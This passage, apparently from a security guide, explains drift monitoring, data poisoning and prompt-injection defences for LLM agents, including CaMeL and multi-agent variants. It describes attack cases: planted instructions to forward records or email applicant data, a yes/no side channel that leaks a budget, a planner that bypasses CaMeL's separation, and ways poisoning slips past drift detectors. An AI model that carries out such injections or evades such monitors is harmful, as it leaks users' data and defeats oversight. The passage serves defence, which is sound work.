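Let X stand for what a model receives and y for the correct answer. The situation the model faces at any time is the joint probability of the two:

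P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines concept drift as a difference in P(X, y) between two times. P(X, y) is the product of P(X), which describes how often each kind of input arrives, and P(y | X), which describes which answers are correct for a given input, so a change in either can cause drift.

Input drift is a change in P(X). It occurs when a weather model trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data. It would also occur if the company opened an office in Japan and staff began asking about hotels in Osaka, even though the travel rules stayed the same.

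Drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers is a change in P(y | X). For example, if the finance department raises the hotel limit from $180 to $200, the old answer becomes wrong, but employees keep asking the same question, so nobody could detect the change by studying the questions.

Output drift is a change in what the system says or does, such as a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of expense claims it approves. A change in the claims submitted could explain this, but so could an altered system prompt or a false note in the assistant's memory.

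Drift also varies in speed. The data can change suddenly, shift in many small steps, or mix old and new patterns for a while. Some patterns disappear and return, as holiday spending does every year.

### Hostile and ordinary change

The NSA's guidance lists some innocent causes of drift. A data feed may switch from miles to kilometres, an antivirus program may encounter a new type of malware, or a merger may change which employees open which files. The guidance's rule of thumb for recognising attacks is that gradual change is more likely to be ordinary drift, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model.

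The rule has exceptions. The switch from miles to kilometres is abrupt but harmless, and a patient attacker can make a large change in small steps.

Monitoring alone cannot show whether a change is an attack, because ordinary changes can produce the same measurements. Suppose a growing share of the passages that the assistant retrieves comes from outside websites. The purchasing department may have added thirty suppliers, or one supplier may have published pages worded to match staff questions. To find out which happened, someone has to identify the passages behind the rise and check who supplied them, which is much easier with provenance records.

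*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks have the same difficulty with credit scoring. Suppose a bank's model treats people as high-risk if lenders have checked their credit more than twice in two months. If a new lender then checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, the whole population looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. The bank's monitor can report the shift but not its cause.

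### How a monitor works

Most monitors that compare data over time have five parts:

- a reference window, which is a stretch of data that represents normal conditions;
- a current window, which is the latest data;
- a distance, which is a number that expresses how much the two windows differ;
- a threshold, above which the monitor raises an alarm;
- a response, such as asking a person to investigate, pausing retraining or retraining the model.

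The population stability index, or PSI, is a distance that banks commonly use. The monitor sorts the data into bins, such as income bands or types of question. If q is a bin's share of the reference window and p is its share of the current window, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) ln(p/q)

The index is zero when every share is the same. Otherwise it is positive, since (p − q) and ln(p/q) always have the same sign. By a common rule of thumb, a score below 0.1 means no substantial change, a score from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher score means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

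Suppose outside websites supply 10% of the passages the assistant retrieves in a normal month, and 15% in the next. There are two bins, outside passages and all others:

(0.15 − 0.10) ln(0.15/0.10) + (0.85 − 0.90) ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.020 + 0.003 = 0.023

This is far below 0.1, so the monitor stays silent. Now suppose the share goes on rising by five points a month.

| Share from outside websites | PSI against the previous month | PSI against the original month |
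|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 20% | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| 25% | 0.014 | 0.165 |
| 30% | 0.013 | 0.270 |
| 35% | 0.011 | 0.395 |

A monitor that compares each month with the one before never comes close to raising an alarm. Its scores fall over time because each five-point step is smaller relative to the share that outside websites already have. If the monitor keeps the original month as its reference, its score passes 0.1 in the third month and 0.25 in the fourth. The slow rise looks like ordinary drift by the NSA's rule of thumb, even if one supplier caused all of it.

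However, a fixed reference becomes outdated. After two years of legitimate changes, the comparison with the original month could trigger an alarm every time. The company could run both comparisons, using the previous month to catch sudden changes and an approved baseline to catch slow ones. It should update the baseline only after someone has examined what changed and why, because an attacker can gradually shift a baseline that updates automatically.

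### Detectors that watch errors, and late answers

Sequential detectors update their results with every new item instead of waiting for the end of a month. One of them, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), dates from 2006 and counts the items a classifier processes between consecutive mistakes. It adds two standard deviations to the average of these gaps and stores the highest value this sum has reached. EDDM issues a warning and starts saving recent items if the sum falls below 95% of that maximum, and it reports drift if the sum falls below 90%.

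If the record for the company's mail classifier were 200 messages, EDDM would issue a warning below 190 and signal drift below 180. Khan and Sadaoui say that EDDM detects gradual changes better than its predecessor, which counts errors, but is sensitive to noise and therefore prone to false alarms.

EDDM can count mistakes only if someone supplies the correct answers, which may arrive late. A bank that expects five of 100 new customers to default within a year has to wait the full year to check the estimate. The company might learn within hours that the classifier had filed a brochure as an invoice, but an inflated invoice could go unnoticed until the annual accounts.

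Monitors that compare only inputs or outputs do not have to wait, but they are more prone to false alarms. A monitor that compares only inputs also misses a change in the correct answers, such as the new hotel limit. The company could shorten the delay by having staff check a small random sample of decisions every week.

### False alarms

A statistically significant change can be too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and 50.5% male at a later review, with 100,000 customers in each sample. By a standard significance test, the chance of so large a difference arising by luck is 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its customers had changed, though few bankers would care about a change of this size. The population stability index (PSI) for the same change is only about 0.0001.

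The PSI has the opposite weakness, because its usual thresholds do not depend on the amount of data. With m items in k bins, chance alone produces a score of roughly (k − 1)/m. A team that sorts 90 questions a week into ten equally common types would often score close to 0.1 when nothing had changed. If a type that used to occur is absent one week, the index becomes infinite.

Small bins can also dominate the score. A bin that grows from 0.5% to 8% adds about 0.21 by itself. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) treats this as a source of false alarms and proposes calculating a standard error for the index, so that users can choose an acceptable error rate. A defender, however, may want an alarm when a rare kind of message becomes sixteen times as common.

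False alarms add up when a company tracks many measurements. If it checks 40 every week and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 21 false alarms a year. Raising the thresholds would reduce them but would also let an attacker cause larger changes without being detected. Averaging the measurements into one number can hide changes that cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population in which two characteristics shift, one lowering risk and the other raising it, so that the average risk stays the same.

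### What random samples miss

A reviewer could inspect a random sample of the data instead of monitoring its overall distribution. If a share s of the documents is poisoned, the reviewer must examine about 3/s documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. The same arithmetic applies to test questions that might contain a trigger.

Suppose the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly's largest model sit among 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each. Then the poisoned share, s, is slightly less than one in a million, and the reviewer must examine about 3.1 million documents. This would take a full-time reviewer about 25 years at a minute per document.

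In Karunanidhi's test of an agent's memory, false notes made up 1.2% of its contents. At that rate, about 250 false notes are enough for an attack, and producing them would take an afternoon.

Both figures apply only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned document they read. If the reviewer notices only one in ten, the figures grow tenfold, to 31 million documents or 2,500 notes.

A drift monitor would not detect the 250 poisoned documents either. They change the share of any type of document by at most about one in a million, so the PSI stays practically at zero. The model's outputs would also not drift until somebody used the trigger. Drift monitoring is therefore better suited to attacks that need volume, such as filling search results with one supplier's pages, than to a small number of poisoned documents in a huge collection.

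### Changes that common detectors cannot see

A monitor can miss even a large change if the change follows certain patterns. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies these patterns for detectors that compare two windows of data. The paper considers an ideal detector that has unlimited data and raises an alarm at any difference between the windows, so what it misses depends only on how it chooses them.

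| Reference window | Changes that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| The stretch just before the current window, of the same length | A pattern that repeats exactly once per window length |
| A fixed stretch at the start | A later pattern that repeats once per window length and has the same average as the reference |
| Everything up to now | Any change during the initial reference period, if the data then stays at that period's average |

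A monitor that compares whole weeks with the original baseline can miss changes within the week. Suppose requests to change a supplier's bank details normally make up 10% of the company's mail each day, but later make up 70% on Mondays and none on other days. If the amount of mail is the same every day, any seven-day window still averages 10%, so the monitor detects no change. An attacker who can add messages but not remove legitimate ones would struggle to produce this pattern. Changes made while the company collects its baseline are a more practical worry. If a supplier was already planting pages then, the monitor will treat them as normal.

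The steady monthly rise in the PSI example goes undetected for a different reason. The ideal detector would flag every five-point step, but a real monitor needs a threshold above zero to avoid constant false alarms, and small steps fall below it.

Hinder and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 data points, running each combination of stream and detector 500 times. The results matched the theory in all but one combination. The theory covers the choice of windows, but a poor choice of distance can also hide a change. Some detectors examine one feature at a time and miss changes in how features relate to each other. For example, half of a company's invoices might come from new suppliers and half might exceed $1,000, with no connection between the two. If all the large invoices later came from new suppliers, each share would still be 50%.

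Using several detectors helps because a change must escape all of them to go unnoticed. For example, one detector might compare each seven-day window with the one before it, and another might do the same with five-day windows. A pattern that escapes both has to repeat every seven days and every five days, which is possible only if every day looks the same.

A drift detector's blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Their detector flagged weekends as drift when it used one-day windows, but mainly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows, because the weekly pattern cancelled out.

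### Attacks on monitored systems

Many monitors respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data, which an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two ways to do this. An attacker can insert a consistent set of false examples during a quiet period, so that the detector declares drift and the model adapts to them. An attacker can also insert contradictory examples during a real change, so that the model adapts slowly or not at all. If the company pays people to label unusual items, false examples also use up the labelling budget, even when the labellers recognise them.

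Korycki and Krawczyk argued that the detectors of the time could not distinguish real drift from hostile drift, because they measured only how much the data had changed. They built a detector that was more resistant to attack, using a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. A change in the trend of its reconstruction errors signals drift. During training, the network limits the influence of extreme examples and ignores inputs that look corrupted.

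Korycki and Krawczyk tested their new detector against five existing ones on 12 data streams, six of them artificial. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label, and in another they inserted between 10 and 100 groups of 250 false examples. As the amount of poison grew, classifiers that relied on the older detectors lost accuracy, often falling close to the level of guessing. With the new detector, accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But random labels are a mild test, because the attacker did nothing to adapt to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also expected hostile examples to be a small and perhaps periodic part of the data, while real drift becomes steadily more common. An attacker who steadily increases the amount of poison would not fit that description.

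Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on systems that combine a malware classifier with a drift detector. The detector ranks new programs by how unusual they are, and an analyst examines the top 500, out of 6,212 programs in one test month for Windows and 4,103 for Android. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malicious program harmless and the detector ranks it below the top 500. The attackers knew 10% of the training data and practised on substitute models.

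Bigger changes to a program worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, one method's success rate rose from 77.7% with the smallest changes to 100% with larger ones, although the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the program. A detector called CADE was then added, which measures how far a program is from the centre of each known class. With CADE in place, increasing the changes beyond a certain size made the overall attack less successful, because it gave the program features unlike anything in the training data.

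Another detector, Transcendent, measures how far a program is from the boundary between the malicious and harmless classes. A heavily altered program can be far from the centre of the harmless class, so CADE flags it, but also far from the boundary, so Transcendent does not. Which attacks stand out therefore depends on the detector's design.

Poisoning followed a similar pattern. The attackers added a trigger to harmless programs without changing their correct labels, and the defender then retrained on them. On the Windows data, 100 poisoned programs were enough for the attack to succeed every time against the classifier alone. With detectors that compress and reconstruct the data, adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful overall. The detector had to separate the many poisoned programs, but there wasn't enough room near the centre of the harmless class, so it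 moved programs with the trigger further out.

A drift detector can thus make attacks harder, especially for an attacker who makes excessive changes. It was not dependable in these tests, since many attacks still got past both defences. The attackers also designed each change using one substitute model at a time, so an attacker who targeted the classifier and the detector together might do better.

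Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, examined whether drift alarms coincide with poisoned examples. They trained five kinds of classifier on a stream of network traffic from household devices and ran EDDM on the results. When they gave examples wrong labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned example. When they added noise to 40% of the examples, one classifier set off 24 alarms, one of which coincided with a poisoned example.

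These counts probably understate the connection between poisoning and alarms, because EDDM responds to a run of errors and need not react at the poisoned example itself. If the 24 alarms had been placed at random, about ten would have fallen on poisoned examples. The total number of alarms is more informative. One classifier produced 13 alarms both on clean data and with 40% of the labels wrong, while another went from none to 15. The study used only one dataset and did not repeat its runs, so it cannot show how typical this is, but it supports the researchers' warning that an alarm is not proof of poisoning.

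No method of monitoring for drift is settled yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on 87 papers and three workshops, lists drift detection among the unsolved problems and leaves open how often an organisation should check. It also found that validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use were only beginning to appear.

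### Restoring an earlier version

The usual response to drift is to retrain on recent data, which makes sense when the change is real. In the general procedure that Khan and Sadaoui describe, the classifier keeps a window of recent data, drops older items to make room for new ones, retrains on the window and then empties it. If an attacker caused the drift, this procedure trains the model on the attacker's examples and may leave no earlier data to return to.

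If a trained model has been poisoned, the company would have to train it again or go back to a version from before the attack. The NSA notes that adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples does nothing for a model that is already trained.

Before retraining the assistant, the company needs to save a version it can restore. The copy should have a signed hash and include the fine-tuning examples, documents, memory, system prompt and settings as well as the model. If the company restored only the model, a false note in the assistant's memory or a false limit in the handbook would remain. A database that keeps old entries unaltered, as the NSA recommends for tracing poisoned data, would also let the company reconstruct the data as it was on a given date.

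How long a company needs to keep old versions depends on how late an alarm can come. In the PSI example, the comparison with the original month passes 0.1 only in the third month of the rise, so the versions from the two months before the alarm already contain some of the new material. If the company discovers inflated invoices only in its annual accounts, it needs versions more than a year old. The NSA acknowledges that organisations sometimes have to delete old data that is no longer relevant, but a company that does so can no longer restore it.

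Restoring the old version also removes every legitimate change made since then. The assistant would quote last year's hotel limit and might not know about the office in Japan. Staff would have to check where each change came from before adding the legitimate ones back. Until they finish, the company could let the assistant answer questions but require a person to approve every payment.

Saved versions of a model are also useful when there has been no attack. If an old pattern returns, as seasonal ones do, operators can switch to a version that has already learned it instead of retraining on recent data.

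## Design principles and the case for systemic defence

Saved versions, audits and signature checks all cost money, and a company on a limited budget has to decide what to pay for next. The case for spending on systemic defences before doing more work on filters rests on four premises:

1. Some attacks that do serious damage are cheap.
2. A defence that only inspects content cannot make an attack cost more than it costs to change the content.
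3. Forging an item's origin, history or permissions costs an attacker more than changing its content.
4. Controlling origin, history and permissions costs the defender less than the losses it prevents.

If all four are true, such controls are worth buying, but not necessarily first. Suppose $10,000 spent on signing and access controls would prevent $30,000 in losses, while a $1,000 filter would prevent $20,000. Both are worth the money, but the filter prevents more loss per dollar. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that already has a filter and would gain little by improving it.

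### Cheap attacks and the short list of incidents

Critics can object that few damaging attacks of this kind are on record. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked for malicious attacks on working systems, mainly in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Of the eight examples they selected, six were academic experiments or reported flaws. In the costliest case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues found no poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge of the system, and put the probability of poisoning close to zero.

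That estimate rests partly on the idea that a poisoner who must change a lot of data would do better to use another attack. Two years later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could be enough. The search also left out manual attacks, which require the fewest resources because they need no special tools. One example is the attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users until they taught it to write racist posts.

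Incidents can also lag years behind a vulnerability. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's NCSC, David C notes that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old but that attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. He expects a similar wave of prompt injection attacks if developers build language models into most applications without planning for them.

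The short list is therefore weak evidence that attacks are expensive, but better evidence that they have been rare. How rare they are affects whether a defence is worth its cost.

### How far inspection can raise the price

Filters do make some attacks harder, most clearly jailbreaks. This is compatible with the premise about inspection, which is only that a filter can make an attack no harder than the easiest change that gets past it and still works. That change can be difficult for a jailbreak, whose dangerous meaning has to survive the disguise, but it is very easy for a false hotel limit.

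David C similarly warns against trying to stop prompt injection by blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, but says that marking outside text as data can make a model less likely to follow instructions in it. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* give an example from image recognition, where compressing a picture as a JPEG can sometimes undo the tiny changes an evasion attack depends on. The principles also warn that filters need regular review, because attackers may find ways around them.

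The premise is therefore a good reason not to rely on filters against false facts, biased selections and reworded instructions, but it gives little reason to spend less on filters against jailbreaks.

### Buying or stealing a trusted origin

An attacker who cannot forge a trusted origin may be able to acquire one by buying a lapsed domain or using a leaked access token. The attacker then inherits the trust that the original owner earned. An agent can also lose the trust label on content when it summarises what it reads, in which case the attacker does not need to acquire a trusted origin.

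Raff and colleagues consider a similar problem with labelled data. They recommend signing each item together with its label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature. An attacker then has to alter an item before anyone labels it, or get hired as a labeller and add enough bad labels without being caught. Both routes affect only new data, so the defender can return to an earlier version of the dataset.

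Hiring several labellers makes bribery or infiltration harder. Suppose three randomly chosen labellers vote on each picture and the attacker controls a share f of all labellers. The attacker decides the label when at least two of the three are under the attacker's control, which has a probability of

3f² − 2f³

If f is 10%, this is 2.8%, compared with 10% when one labeller decides alone. In a collection of 50,000 pictures, the attacker would decide about 1,400 labels instead of 5,000, which could still be enough for an attack whose success depends on the number of poisoned examples. The NCSC also recommends vetting labellers according to the harm they could do, and dividing a dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it.

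A rule that trusts data because of its origin is only as strong as the easiest way to obtain an origin the rule accepts. If the rule trusts a web address, an attacker may only need to buy a lapsed domain. If it trusts a file only when its hash matches that of an inspected copy, the attacker must corrupt the inspection or replace the list of hashes. Some origins are harder to obtain than others, so a defender should assess how an attacker could obtain an origin, and how difficult that would be, before relying on it.

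### The break-even model

Whether a defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm each one does. Robust models are trained so that attackers cannot reliably force them into errors, but they are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues built a simple model of how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up for this protection.

Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The expected cost per decision is then

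ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If the two kinds of error cost the same, the costs are proportional to 1 − A + pA for the ordinary model and 1 − A + z for the robust one. The robust model is therefore worthwhile only if

z < pA

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on inputs that aren't attacks, and attacks make up 1% of all inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must reach 94.05%. For example, if the company's mail classifier receives 10,000 messages, 100 are attacks. The ordinary model gets all 100 wrong, plus 5% of the other 9,900, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with an accuracy of 94.05% makes the same number.

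Equal costs are a strong assumption. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not help recover it. Suppose a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error. Setting the two costs equal then gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The table shows the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting when A is 95%.

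| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error (k) | If 1 input in 100 is an attack | If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 points | 0.01 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 0.09 points |
| 100 | 47.7 points | 0.94 points |

At k = 100 and p = 1%, a robust model that was right less than half the time would still be the cheaper choice, which reverses the advice to avoid robust models. But if attacks are a hundred times rarer, the limit falls back to roughly its original value. The decision depends mainly on the product kp, so a company needs to know how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be.

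A company can estimate p by checking a random sample of decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If it checks 3,000 and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, provided that the reviewers would recognise an attack. At k = 100, the limit could still be as high as 8.6 points, so the robust model may be worth using even when the check finds no attacks.

The formula favours the robust model by assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If half of all attacks still defeat the robust model and its normal error rate applies to the rest, the limit at k = 100 and p = 1% falls from 47.7 points to 31.9. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, so the ordinary model may do better than the formula assumes.

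The formula also leaves out the extra cost of training. If this is D and the company makes N decisions, the robust model pays for itself only if

N × cₙ × [kp(A − z) − (1 − p)z] > D

Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy and the company makes 100,000 decisions. With A at 95% and p at 1%, the saving is $450 if k is 1 and about $94,000 if k is 100. Raff and colleagues report that an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train and that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. At k = 1, even the cheapest robust model would probably cost more to train than it saved.

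### What an origin rule costs

Raff and colleagues advise most firms against robust models and recommend changing the system around the model instead, with measures such as signed labels, reviews of randomly chosen decisions, and sign-up with a credit card to make attacks riskier. For the tax office, they suggest issuing a cryptographic key after registration in person. They exempt governments, banks and successful suppliers of models to other companies from the advice against robust models, because these organisations face determined attackers or offer them large rewards.

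The same arithmetic applies to a rule that excludes data of unknown origin, with z now standing for the accuracy lost by excluding it. Suppose the rule lowers the mail classifier's accuracy by two percentage points and stops every attack. The rule is then worthwhile if kp is above about 0.0215. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, each attack must do at least 215 times as much harm as an ordinary error. An inflated invoice could easily do that much harm, but a brochure in the wrong folder would not.

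The objection about lost data is serious, because the strict hash check that Carlini and colleagues tested would have discarded most of the images still available. Accuracy may fall by much less than the amount of data, because a model can learn similar things from the remaining images. But a dialect or a rare disease may appear only on websites that nobody can vouch for.

The NCSC recommends using untrusted data only as a last resort, and suggests using limited or synthetic data instead. It acknowledges that these alternatives also have problems. Generative models can amplify patterns in the original data, and images from game engines carry characteristics of the engine. Strict demands for records can also exclude small makers.

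The premise about cost is thus easiest to defend for controls that discard no data. Pinning a model version or removing a former contractor's access, for example, costs little. A company could adopt these controls at once and reserve strict origin rules for data that affects payments.

### The attacker takes the cheapest path

A company can spend heavily on one defence and barely affect an attacker who has another way in. If each path to the same goal has a price, the attacker pays the lowest one:

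attacker's price = min(c₁, c₂, c₃)

Suppose the dishonest supplier could get an inflated invoice approved by rewording an email until it passes the filter, by buying the lapsed domain of another supplier that the company still trusts, or by taking over an employee's account.

| | Reworded email | Lapsed domain | Employee's account | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | $40 | $60 | $3,000 | $40 |
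| Better filter | $4,000 | $60 | $3,000 | $60 |
| Domain checks | $40 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $40 |
| Both | $4,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The better filter makes the path it guards a hundred times as expensive but adds only $20 to the attacker's cost. The domain checks alone add nothing. Using both raises the cost fiftyfold, and only this combination deters an attacker who expects to gain $500.

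This weakens any general rule about what to fund first, because each defence is worth most once the other is in place. The company in the example should budget for both and start with whichever it can finish sooner. The example still supports the argument for systemic controls somewhat, because once a company has bought the better filter, adding a domain check raises the price of an attack by $1,940, while improving the filter further doesn't raise it at all.

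Real attackers also have easier alternatives to attacking the model. Raff and colleagues observe that someone who wants a false diagnosis can alter a patient's record more easily than craft a deceptive medical scan. Malware writers can hide their programs from antivirus software with ready-made packing tools, without using machine learning. But if a company secures its other systems and neglects the model, the model eventually becomes the easiest target.

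### Layers that fail together

An attacker can choose among alternative paths but must get past every defence on the chosen path. Defence in depth means placing several defences on the same path. The NCSC recommends layers of countermeasures that work together, including fixed if-then rules outside the model.

The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose the company has three filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

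0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose all three filters are language models that read the same text, and 5% of attacks are worded well enough to deceive all of them. For each filter to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

One attack in 20 succeeds instead of one in 1,000, although each filter is as good as before. A fourth filter of the same kind would change almost nothing. Phoning the supplier would reduce the rate to about one in 200 if the call caught 90% of the attacks, whatever their wording.

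Four separately developed defences for agents show this kind of overlap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares their results on the AgentDojo benchmark and finds that the few remaining failures occur in the same cases. In one, the user asks the agent to follow a document that tells it to make a payment. This would be a problem for all such designs, because the agent is doing what the user asked. In another, the agent quotes a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark counts the quotation as a successful attack, so this failure is partly a quirk of the scoring.

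The 2022 edition of the NCSC principles suggested making a system more diverse by combining models with different architectures or training them on different parts of the data. If only one part of the data is poisoned, the other models may outvote the affected one, but models built from the same poisoned base model may all fail together. Before adding another layer of defence, a company should therefore ask which attacks would defeat both the new layer and the existing ones.

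### Least privilege and safe defaults

Some controls limit what an attack can achieve instead of trying to stop it. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access it needs for its task. If the company's assistant can read expense claims but cannot pay them, a successful prompt injection produces a bad recommendation but no payment. This reduces the gain, G, in the profit condition p × G > C.

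An agent's privileges are hard to set because its needs change with every request. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a language model processes a party's material, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

The rule is simple and does not depend on recognising an attack, but it can make an agent much less useful. An expense assistant must read a hotel's bill to file a claim, but the rule would then block the claim because the company would not let the hotel file one. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The company could soften the effect by having an employee approve each payment, but the assistant would then save less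 work.

Safe defaults protect people who never change a setting. The NCSC prefers the most secure configuration to be the only option. Where users need a choice, it says the default should be broadly secure against common threats. Such defaults can be inconvenient. For example, if a model loader refused pickle files, some older models would not load until users converted them.

Defaults can matter more than advice. David C credits better defaults and better approaches with making SQL injection rare after a decade of breaches.

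### Separating instructions from data

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate commands from input. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its authority. He advises developers to put less effort into keeping malicious text away from the model and more into fixed rules, outside the model, that limit its actions.

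*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to arrange an agent so that untrusted text has less influence over what it does. Three of them show the range:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not read the results. An assistant could open the right expense form but could not discuss what the form contains.
- **Plan then execute.** The model decides on all its steps before it reads any outside material. A supplier's catalogue could distort a summary but could not add an email to the plan.
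- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and returns an answer in a strict format, such as yes or no to whether the file contains an invoice. Another model uses the answers without seeing the documents, so a malicious file can falsify its own answer but cannot give orders.

Each pattern gains security by giving up flexibility. An agent with a fixed plan cannot adapt when a supplier's reply raises an unexpected problem. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to the plan-then-execute pattern, adds that the pattern needs other controls to cover the remaining risks of agents that use tools.

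### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this separation further. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines Willison's earlier idea of using two models with an older computer security technique that tracks where information goes.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email Priya the cancellation deadline for a hotel in Osaka. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

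1. A planning model reads the request, but not the hotel's message, and writes a short program: find the message, extract the deadline, send it to Priya.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no language model in it, runs these steps.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the deadline. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
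4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy.

If the hotel's message contains an instruction to forward everyone's travel records, the planning model never receives it and the quarantined model cannot carry it out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such agents formally and concludes that, under a fixed plan, an injection can only make an answer wrong, not add an action. Priya could still receive a false deadline and miss the chance to cancel.

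The tags are needed because a wrong answer can also leak secrets. Suppose the quarantined model uses confidential notes to draft a reply to a supplier, whose message contains an instruction to quote the notes. With only a fixed plan, the system would send the reply, notes included. With tags, the reply inherits the restrictions on the notes, and the interpreter blocks it from being sent to the supplier.

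The tags can still miss information that leaks through a choice between actions. Suppose the plan sends a standard acceptance if the quarantined model answers yes and a standard refusal if it answers no. The supplier's message could contain an instruction to answer yes if the company's secret budget exceeds $10,000 and no otherwise. Neither letter contains the budget, so tags that follow only data would not flag either one, but the supplier could learn from the letter it receives whether the budget exceeds $10,000.

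### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that two-model systems cannot handle tasks in which untrusted material specifies the actions. An ordinary request to follow the steps in a supplier's returns form would fail, because the planner would have to list the steps before the form is read.

A capable planner may find a way around this separation and make the system vulnerable again. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL by asking it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out instructions from the file with any of the available tools, which let attackers bypass the separation entirely when policy checks were off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack in the tests, but CaMeL's usefulness collapsed. Randori, another design in the comparison, kept nearly perfect security without the same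 loss, so how much usefulness is lost depends on the design.

Connecting several protected agents creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database to email information about job applicants to an outside address, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack.

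The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user, so its planner added the email. The system leaked the data even though every agent kept to its own plan.

The remedy is to send the request and the untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

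| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

An attacker who knows about the gap can aim for it, as the researchers did in their own example, so the 0.2% understates the risk. The separate channels made the agents less useful, although the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved. All the agents ran without policies on data, so the results cover hijacked plans but not the subtler leaks that tags should prevent. The company would have to add such policies before trusting the system with confidential notes, and the earlier tests suggest that they may reduce usefulness more than the separation does.

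### What the NCSC and the EU ask for

Official guidance differs in how far it favours systemic controls. The NCSC's principles, whose current edition dates from 22 May 2024 (DataGuidance, *UK*, 2024), are voluntary advice for anyone who builds or runs a machine learning system. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

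| | NCSC principles | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
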